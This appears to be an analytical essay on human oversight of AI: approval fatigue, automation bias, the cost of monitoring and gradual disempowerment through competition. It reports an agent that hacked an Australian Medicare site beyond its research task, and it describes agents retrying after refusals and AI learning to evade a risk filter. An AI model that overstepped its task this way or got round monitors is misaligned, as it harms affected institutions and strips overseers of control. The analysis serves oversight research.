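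How much human approval can prevent depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when they are denied permission. If reviewers catch each attempt with probability 0.6, independently, a system that may try five times gets through with probability 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%. If the first refusal leads to an investigation and a shutdown, the probability stays at 40%. If the plan needs five separate approvals, each with the same chance of being caught, it succeeds with probability 0.4^5, or 1%. Approval is therefore most useful against long plans with several visibly odd steps, as long as somebody follows up the first refusal. A system that can break its plan into harmless-looking steps can still get them approved.

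### When there are too many decisions

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions an hour, day and night, and a proper review takes two minutes. One person can review 30 an hour, so about 333 people must be working at all times. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so the employer needs 4.2 times that number, or about 1,400 staff, before allowing for holidays. The table compares this with two cheaper arrangements, again assuming that people catch 60% of the errors in the decisions they review.

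| What people review | Reviewers at work | Total staff | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 333 | 1,400 | 60% |
| A random 2% | 7 | 28 | 1.2% |
| The 5% that a filter ranks as riskiest | 17 | 70 | 48% |

Reviewing a random sample stops almost no errors, but it shows whether the error rate is changing. Using a filter to choose which decisions people review seems to catch the most errors for the time spent, if the riskiest 5% of decisions contain 80% of the errors, as the table assumes. But the filter will probably be another AI system. If it shares the first system's flaws, or the first system has learned what the filter flags, the worst decisions will be among the 95% that nobody reviews.

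OpenAI ran into this problem of scale when it searched its agents' past activity for misconduct. The search covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). One person would need about 66 million years to read all the records, so OpenAI uses AI to help, as 钛媒体's *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* reports. Advanced AI systems are becoming harder to monitor in general, as they do more, work faster and leave records that are harder to interpret.

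Companies can also save the whole cost by dropping review, and competition gives them a reason to.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

People who receive advice from a machine tend to rely on it too much and to discount evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss something the machine didn't flag.

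Human reviewers can become much less accurate when an AI's suggestion is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 40 mammogram cases with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, with 82.3% and 45.5%.

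The AI's suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 cases, so accepting all of them would have given 70% correct ratings. Inexperienced readers got about 62% right overall (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8), and very experienced readers about 71%. Review by very experienced readers was therefore barely better than accepting every suggestion, and review by inexperienced readers made the results worse. This probably doesn't carry over directly to real clinics, where a system that was wrong 30% of the time would not stay in use for long.

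Other experiments found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI advice improved pathologists' performance overall, and clear automation bias occurred in only about 7% of cases. The pathologists were more inclined to stick to their first opinion, whether or not the AI was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. On the test, a stubborn reviewer has a high f and a deferential one has a low d. Either can make review useless, and an organisation can't tell which problem it has without measuring both.

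Both studies cover people who give each case some thought, but someone who supervises an AI agent may see hundreds of permission requests in one session, and many people stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, in some cases because the user had switched on a mode without permission requests. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

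Letting users set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help prevent AI agents from going beyond their tasks. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote rules for which actions an agent could take, couldn't take, or had to ask about. The agent still carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task. Users had approved 133 of these when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

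Approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading, may not eliminate oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. This is a sensible way to supervise actions that are easy to undo, but when an action is hard to undo, the interruption comes too late.

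Fatigue also gets worse as systems get better. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and keeping up their skills in the work itself. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, but the reviewer then has to do the whole job, which could turn the two minutes in the staffing example into twenty.

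### How well people and AI decide together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on joint decisions, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what an approver does.

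On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments in the analysis, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows both patterns with the same interface and equally accurate AI.

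| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. People identifying birds corrected the AI's mistakes and left most of its right answers alone, but people judging hotel reviews overturned more right answers than wrong ones.

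These experiments used older AI, and current models are better than most people at many more tasks, so hotel reviews are probably the more relevant case today. That is evidence against using human approval to raise average accuracy. It is weaker evidence against using approval to prevent catastrophes, because the experiments measured ordinary performance, and a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still stop a catastrophic decision.

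The experiments may also have underestimated people. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or being told the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included feedback. When people got both feedback and an explanation of the AI's output, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though this estimate is uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations.

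No experiment in the set varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so something else may explain the difference. If feedback does matter, human approval should work best for frequent decisions with quick results, such as spotting faulty parts. It should work less well for refusing loans, because the bank never learns whether the customer would have repaid, and for preventing wars, because nobody gets 30 practice rounds.

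People may be more useful giving a second opinion than approving an AI's decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and models make different mistakes. For example, suppose an AI gets 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, a person gets 10% wrong, and their errors are independent. If neither sees the other's answer, they disagree in 14% of cases, which a third judge can settle, and agree on the wrong answer in only 0.5%. Real errors overlap more than this, and a person who sees the AI's answer first judges much less independently.

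### Handing over the judgement

A person can have the final say and still leave the decision to the AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, adopt the AI's moral judgements instead of forming their own, or let the AI make personal decisions for them. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a partner and sent its answers word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

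Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would still include 76,000 with such a risk. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software.

Users rated these conversations more positively than average, but less positively than average when they had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. Since developers train models on such ratings, training a model to please its users might also teach it to take over their decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's own preference models, which score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

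Among conversations that users chose to rate, the problem became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, so this doesn't show that Claude became worse. The study also covers only one company's product and examines each conversation in isolation, so it mostly measures the potential for harm. It provides little evidence about officials or managers, but they too can sign whatever the AI drafts without thinking about it, and requiring their signature doesn't prevent that.

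### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards. Its task was to research medical spending, and nobody had told it to attack anything. It turned to the Medicare site after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

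Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review covering billions of runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that the agency uses for security tips from the public | 83 |
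| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

People oversaw this agent only in name. OpenAI had records that revealed the breach, but nobody there identified it until the company searched them weeks later. The Australian government didn't know about the breach for almost three months, so it had no chance to react while the agent was at work. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patients' records or kept a way back in, but an agent that tried to keep its access would have had up to 54 days before anyone noticed.

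Besides the Medicare site, OpenAI's agents entered a New South Wales government website in June, according to Bot Mutiny, which reports that the company discovered this on 29 September. It was the sixth Australian government site OpenAI had to notify. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

An approval step might not have stopped the agent. A request to open a page of Medicare statistics looks normal for research on medical spending, and a tired reviewer would probably have approved it. A request to send the server unusual commands might have looked stranger, if the approval prompt had explained what they did. Blocking the agent's access to live government websites would have been more reliable, because it doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing a problem.

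## How competition takes people out of decisions

Having a person approve decisions takes time and adds wage costs, so a company that drops this step can undercut one that keeps it. If most organisations do this with most of their decisions, people could lose control of their society without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen, starting from the reasons institutions have for treating people well.

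### Why institutions need people

In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit summarises the argument that economies, states and cultures serve human interests mostly because they can't work without humans. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe and spread them. Once AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people.

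Competition first takes people out of decisions in the economy. Firms replace workers with AI because it costs less, and later replace managers because AI decides faster. People then lose both their wages and their say in what firms do.

The state is affected next, because the economy funds it. Suppose a government spends $100 on a citizen's health and education, and the citizen pays $150 more in tax as a result. Even a selfish ruler would approve the spending. If AI takes over most of the work and the extra tax falls to $15, the same spending loses $85, and the government will continue it only if it cares about its citizens or they can force it to. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, argues that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. If he is right, rivalry between states would stop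 favouring democracy once machines did the fighting and producing.

In culture, AI could produce most of what people read and watch, and keep many of them company. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups, disputes much of the paper but thinks it makes a great point about which cultures survive. A culture that left its members unable to work or survive used to die out. If AI does the work, such a culture can persist, including one that teaches people to hand over as much power to AI as possible.

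Each change makes the others more likely. Workers who have lost their jobs can't strike for better laws, a government funded by AI companies has reason to let them automate further, and a culture that admires automation makes the job losses and the government's policy easier to defend. Kulveit objects that people tend to answer a worry about one system by pointing to another. They expect the state to redistribute income, democratic culture to hold the state accountable, and the economy or the government to fix the culture. But AI makes people less necessary to the economy, the state and culture, so all three could fail together.

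### How obedient AI can displace people

Competition can take people out of decisions without anyone intending it. Suppose a bank lets AI assess loan applications and keeps a committee to review the results. The committee takes a day, while a rival bank answers in a minute, so the bank abolishes the committee. A few years later, nobody at the bank knows enough about lending to question the system, even though the AI has followed every instruction. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that government bodies will do the same, treating human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and removing it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2025, Duvenaud discussed the claim that people would lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told.

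An AI assistant can also disempower a third party without disobeying anyone. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows this in a simulated grid world, where an assistant helps one person while a bystander shares the space. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and serve its user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the generated settings, compared with 27% when the assistant tried to maximise its user's power to act. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. These rates can't be carried over to real economies.

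A person may also stay in the process but contribute little. Sharma and colleagues studied chatbot users who let Claude make their choices. They suggest that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output no longer reflected human values. Important work would then move away from what people want, even though people were still nominally doing it.

### Critch's production web

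Andrew Critch, a co-author of *ARCHES*, described the economic part of this process in 2021. His essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system is the cause. The main one goes as follows:

1. Competing companies sell software that can manage staff, and managers find that it can do almost their entire job.
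2. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.
3. Highly automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing start to trade mainly with each other. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, and they retire their remaining workers on generous terms.
4. These firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without records to audit.
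5. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered.
6. People realise that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down.
7. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, which kills people but not machines.

Critch then varies the story. In some versions, software replaces engineers before managers, or banks automate themselves and keep their customers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules attract more business and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Every version has the same ending, and a fast one, in which automated organisations broker deals in a new digital currency, reaches it soon after the start of its second year.

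Critch calls this kind of process a "robust agent-agnostic process". It continues when someone drops out, and it doesn't depend on who takes which step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since anyone can lead and the others keep going if one person wanders off. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay behind. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company would not stop the production web, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure on all the companies.

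Critch also applies the idea to war. Two countries threaten to annihilate each other if their monitoring systems detect an attack, and one system raises a false alarm. War starts whether machines retaliate automatically or human officers believe the alarm and follow their public instructions. Human involvement doesn't prevent the war in this example because the officers have the same false information and orders as the machines.

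The weakest part of the production web story is the sixth step. If the firms' AI obeys shareholders, it is unclear why it would let them starve. An obedient automated chief executive would trade and expand like any other, but it would spend the profits as the owners wished and warn them if food was running out. Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A board that meets its automated chief executive every week to correct its course finds that the meetings slow the company down. It then holds fewer meetings, even after the AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well. The boards would all prefer to slow down together, but they fail to reach an agreement. If each of 100 such steps preserved 99% of what the owners wanted, only about 37% would be left, unless someone corrected the errors along the way.

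The critics also doubt that looking after people would put a firm or country at much disadvantage. Suppose two economies would each grow by 20% a year if they reinvested everything, but one spends some of its output on people. If it spends 10%, its growth falls to 18%, and after ten years the other economy is 18% larger. If it spends 0.1%, the other economy is only 0.2% larger. A very rich automated economy could therefore support everyone with a small share of its output and barely fall behind its competitors. Critch accepts this for the long run but thinks that ignoring human values gives a considerable advantage early on, when the most ruthless competitors might win permanently.

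### Which steps need many competitors

Competition matters most when an organisation would like to keep people involved but can't afford to. Let b be what an actor gains by keeping them, including any value it places on their wellbeing. Let d be the direct cost in wages and delay, and s what the actor would lose to rivals that have already replaced people. An actor without rivals keeps people involved if

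b > d,

but an actor with rivals does so only if

b > d + s.

Suppose d is 5, s is 30 and b is 15. Each of several competitors would be better off if they all kept people involved, but each replaces people because b is less than d + s, which is 35. A single actor with the same values would keep people involved. This is the same problem as in Gan's race, where developers go faster than they would under a common rule.

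But b also depends on how useful people are. If AI replaces so many workers and soldiers that b falls to 3, a single actor has no reason to keep people involved either. Its choice then depends on how much it cares about people, who have no rival actor to turn to if it neglects them.

| Step | Many competitors | One actor |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes cheaper and better than people | Rivalry probably speeds this up | It can still happen |
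| Organisations replace people | Those that refuse fall behind | The actor can refuse and accept lower output |
| The state stops needing taxpayers and soldiers | Rival states push it to spend on AI and weapons instead | It has no rivals to arm against, but needs people even less |
| Ideas in favour of handing over power spread | Many producers compete for attention | The actor can promote or suppress them |
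| People try to reverse the process | The main competitors have to agree | The actor can decide alone, if it wants to |

The first step and the loss of the state's need for people can happen without many competitors, but the pressure to replace people against one's own wishes requires them. Critch thinks that factories that build more factories are more likely to cover the Earth if there are several actors, because competition favours whoever produces fastest, but he accepts that a single actor could build them too. Thousands of firms competing under a world government would face the same pressure, though the government could set a rule for all of them without worrying that a foreign country would gain.

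### Ownership and votes

Job losses would be an early sign that institutions were starting to need people less. A lasting fall in the share of national income that goes to wages, or in the share of tax revenue that comes from work, would be stronger evidence. But losing wages does not by itself take the economy away from people, because people own the companies. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI can invest it for them as well as anyone could. If AI systems earn wages, competition between them might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%.

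This works better for humanity as a whole than for most people. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and capital income 40%, and the richest tenth of people earn 25% of the wages and own 70% of the capital. They receive 43% of all income. If wages disappear, they receive 70%, and everyone else's share falls from 57% to 30%. If total income grew tenfold meanwhile, the other 90% of people would still have about five times as much income as before, but anyone who owned no capital would have no income. Davidson accepts that the trend points strongly towards concentrated wealth, but he disputes the claim that all humans lose power.

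In the discussion of Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson answered that they already do. But if enforcement failed in a world without wages, the consequences would be worse than they are today. Someone who loses their savings now can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve, and without wages almost everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Another reply pointed out that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The same restriction applied to AI systems, so it gives an advantage to people with better access, not to AI.

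People might also own something in name only. Kulveit notes that British tax officials still collect revenue on behalf of His Majesty, but the king has little say in how it is spent. A commenter objected that British monarchs did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but not that a ruler can lose power without noticing.

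Citizens could use their votes to spread ownership while those votes still count. Davidson suggests that the state give everyone money to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that their income would not depend on a new political decision every year. Citizens are more likely to get such a scheme while the state needs their work. A later government could still repeal the law, but a large class of owners would have the means to defend it.

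Money also gives people influence over culture, because whoever pays decides what sells. Davidson expects people who choose content that is good for them to do visibly better than those who don't, and others to copy them. Kulveit thinks this reverses cause and effect, because culture shapes what people want to buy. If AI makes excellent content cheap, groups that defend human interests might counter this by holding people's attention with only 1% of the spending on content. But people have to want that content, and companies that earn money from clicks will keep offering something more tempting.

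### Aligned advisers

Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could lose power if their AI is aligned. There are only dozens of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and each could ask a truthful superintelligent adviser whether current policies will end in disaster. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also expects a slow loss of power to leave time to respond, with millions of AI researchers available to fix remaining flaws in alignment.

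One reply is that a warning doesn't remove the temptation. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* imagines a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting the AI do as it pleases with the leader's domain afterward. If some leaders accept such deals, others may have to follow to avoid falling behind. Even if all the leaders want to stop, they have to settle how to divide the gains from an agreement, and no division is obviously correct. They may also be unable to check each other's AI, because each side will refuse inspectors it doesn't trust.

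An AI adviser may not work for the leader personally. According to Kulveit, if a government's AI is aligned with the state as an institution, officials could end up approving whatever it proposes. If it is aligned with the president, the country moves towards a personal dictatorship, which the rest of the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asks why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals. They might, if they still understood its work well enough to notice and had the authority to change those goals.

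For ordinary people, the equivalent proposal is an AI for everyone that represents its user's interests. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* was unsure whether the paper's concern is that people might never get such systems or that the systems might not be enough. Kulveit supports the first concern by arguing that the most capable AI will probably come from a powerful company or government, after weaker AI has already made people less important to it. Building an AI that answers to each citizen personally would first require a large transfer of power to individuals.

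Davidson also makes the strongest case he can against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 developers compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling systems that tell unwelcome truths. People come to believe that AI deserves to pursue its own aims. To keep up, each person has to use systems that deliver a little value and devote more than 99% of resources to aims that no human shares. The AI never seizes power, and too many people profit or deny the problem for anyone to coordinate a response. Davidson finds this story coherent but doubts that culture would change so much, especially if older generations stopped dying off.

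He also makes the more basic objection that leaving decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Most patients, for example, care more about whether a diagnosis is correct than whether a human made it. It is harder to compare AI and human decisions about who governs, because people who can no longer reverse a decision depend on the AI having been right about their interests and on those interests not changing.

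### Whether people would resist

All these arguments leave out the possibility of a revolt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster with almost no opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, but people who feel threatened also organise, strike and vote. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters struck in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier protesters.

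Jedlička expects the conflict to be among people as much as between people and machines. Those whose income depends on AI would defend it against those who had lost their jobs or their autonomy. Countries would also differ, since the European Union's worker protections might soften the shock and the Chinese Communist Party could restrict AI more directly. Fear of advanced AI might alone be enough to change the outcome, if it led people to limit development before the technology arrived. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

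The historical examples also suggest that resistance may fail, because the machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the spread of machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-assisted security forces to contain a revolt, and such forces would not depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire. A country that restricted AI could still fall behind its neighbours, as in Critch's version with competing regulators. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. A failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt began. By then, a strike might no longer stop anything, so resistance has the best chance while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

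## Which values last under one actor and under many

Once people can no longer stop anything by striking or voting, the future depends on the values of whoever still holds power. A single ruler's values may last because nobody can overturn them, while among many actors, the values that last may be the ones that help their holders grow, even if nobody would have chosen them.

### How one actor could make its values permanent

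Past rulers lost control of the future because they died, their heirs wanted different things, their officials didn't follow their rules or foreigners invaded. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these causes of change. An institution with enough power to defend itself might then pursue the same goals for millions of years. They define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out. This can happen long before the feature exists. For example, if one country wins control of superintelligence, that may determine much about laws written a century later.

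Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, restates the argument for a world government that wants to keep a constitution forever. The government would take four steps:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It lets this AI run the country, or builds all military and police AI to obey the constitution and to consult this AI in doubtful cases.
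3. It stores copies of the AI's weights in several places.
4. As the enforcers learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

In the last step, this government could put its question to a perfect copy of the original interpreter. Human courts have no equivalent when judges argue about what the framers of the US constitution meant.

Copying also makes the goals very hard to destroy. Suppose the government keeps five copies and replaces any lost ones every January, and each copy has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, all five disappear in the same year with probability 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. But the copies all share any flaw in the original.

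Death and disloyalty could also stop threatening a dictator's rule. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If most citizens are AI systems, the government can design them to approve of it, and then needs no secret police. New inventions have often upset old regimes, but they will do so less often as fewer important inventions remain.

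A regime doesn't need all of this on its first day. If it can hold on for 10 years, it can use them to prepare for the next 20, and those to prepare for the next 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of falling in the first 10 years and a 5% chance in the next 20, and the risk keeps halving as the periods double in length. Its chance of lasting forever is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% per period, the regime would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods and would eventually fall.

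Lock-in can still fail. The enforcing AI may never have had the intended goal, in which case the regime preserves the wrong one. A case may also arise that the constitution doesn't settle because its authors never imagined it. For example, a clause that protects "every person" doesn't settle whether a thousand copies of one digital mind count as one person or a thousand, and the stored original may not answer as the authors would have. The regime might also encounter an alien civilisation, or lose control of a distant colony before its enforcers arrive. These failures are accidental, and whatever replaces the regime may be worse.

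The ruler could also change their mind. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might give up power or think hard about how to use it, but considers this less likely when no opponent can demand reasons.

### What spreads when many compete

Bostrom described a different danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined minds that can copy themselves and compete for work. Some spend part of their time on things that people value for their own sake, such as humour, art and friendship, while others only work. If the ones that only work make more copies, the rest gradually disappear. The result could be a technologically advanced civilisation in which no one has a life worth living, and perhaps no one is conscious.

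Dan Hendrycks made a similar argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, traits that persist into the next generation, and variants that spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions, since they differ from each other, developers base new systems on old ones, and some systems attract more users. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, argues that selection often favours selfish traits, meaning those that expand AI's influence at people's expense. An AI can be selfish in this sense without bad intentions, for example by helping its developers build a cleverer successor that happens to be harder to understand, which leaves people with less control.

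A small difference in growth is enough for selfish systems to take over. Take two populations of AI systems that start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows 10% a year. The other spends a tenth of its growth on people and grows 9%. After t years, the generous population's share of the total is

1 / (1 + (1.10/1.09)^t).

The table shows this share and how it changes under other assumptions. The selfish population grows 10% a year in every row except the one with a rule.

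| What the generous population does | Its growth | Share after 100 years | Share after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends a tenth of its growth on people | 9% | 29% | 1% |
| Spends a hundredth of its growth on people | 9.9% | 48% | 39% |
| Waits, and gives later | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Spends a tenth, under a rule that makes the others do the same | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| Spends a tenth, and people reward it with extra business | 11% | 71% | 99% |

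People would not be poor in the top row, at least at first. After 100 years, the generous population and its spending on people are both about 5,500 times their original size. The danger is that the selfish population, which by then holds 71% of everything, may be able to take the rest.

### What could stop selfish systems from winning

Growth at 10% a year can't last for 500 years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* mentions that expanding into space might provide a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 10% a year, a billionfold increase takes about 220 years, and the generous population still holds about 12% of the total by then.

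The outcome then depends on the offence-defence balance. If attack is easier, selection continues through conquest, and populations that spend resources on people have less left for weapons. If defence is easier, the generous population can keep its 12% indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this could happen if star systems prove easy to defend, because whoever settles or buys them early could then hold them for good. A many-actor world can therefore also lock in, with the division of resources becoming permanent when expansion ends.

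A population that cares about people can also avoid falling behind by reinvesting everything now and giving later. Patient altruists might outgrow people who spend their wealth on themselves. But patience helps any long-term goal, including selfish ones such as building monuments to oneself across the galaxy. Waiting also does nothing for people who need help in the meantime, and as long as growth continues, there is always a reason to wait another year. The population would have to keep its intention to give through centuries of copying and redesign. The same technology that lets a dictator preserve a constitution would make this easier.

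If a rule makes everyone spend a tenth of their growth on people, nobody falls behind the others by doing so. Bostrom proposed this kind of remedy, arguing that in some conditions only global coordination could prevent the loss of everything people value, by changing which traits succeed. Such coordination doesn't necessarily require a single ruler. MacAskill suggests that two countries could bind themselves with a treaty if each could verify that all military and police AI in both countries was aligned with the treaty.

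Such a rule can work for a while despite some cheating, but not forever. If 1% of the systems evade it and grow at 10% while the rest grow at 9%, the evaders hold only about 2.5% of the total after 100 years but 49% after 500. The rule also has to be agreed early, because a population that has already outgrown the others has no reason to sign. This is one argument for Forethought's proposal to delay the widespread settlement of space and restrict grabs for resources there until countries agree on how to divide them.

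Selection may even favour systems that serve people, as in the last row of the table. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that animals evolved to be selfish because they competed for resources, whereas people select AI for being useful. The likely result is a sycophant that agrees with its users' mistakes rather than a tyrant. This describes today's market fairly well, but it stops being true if AI systems become each other's main customers, as in Critch's production web. The advantage also depends on people continuing to pay for it. In that row, the generous population reaches 71% after 100 years, but if people then run out of money to reward it and its growth falls to 9%, it loses that advantage in about another 100 years.

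*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages that reproduce according to how people respond to them. In the model, selection also acts on the human behaviour and resources that keep AI aligned. This seems a better framing than asking whether selection makes AI selfish, because the answer to that question can change as people's position changes.

The kind of competition also matters. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents in a simulated world without telling them how to behave. Attacks disappeared when all the agents survived and competed only to reproduce, which required attracting a mate. The agents had learned from human writing, so they may have been imitating courtship as people describe it. The result is weak evidence of how systems would behave after centuries of competition.

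### Whether competition produces recognisable values

In a December 2025 talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognisable Values?*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned the idea that competition destroys everything except the drive to grow. Human kindness is a product of fierce competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and affection, anger at cheats and even envy of the very powerful help hold groups together. Competition can also produce variety. Many species of plankton coexist in a nearly uniform ocean, though they compete for the same sunlight. One reason is that when a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it.

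Millidge gives six conditions for cooperative values to evolve, and several ways in which AI might not meet them. The table pairs the two.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One system may be stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides have something to win | Systems that each want only one thing have less to trade |
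| A need to prevent cheating | Much of human morality deals with cheats | If systems can read each other's minds, these values may be unnecessary |
| Memory and reputation | A cheat loses future partners | Systems that merge or split may have no lasting identity |
| Communication | Large groups need diplomacy | AI probably does better than people here |
| Limited computing power | A rule such as "don't steal" saves working out every case | A system that can calculate exactly when to cheat doesn't need the rule |

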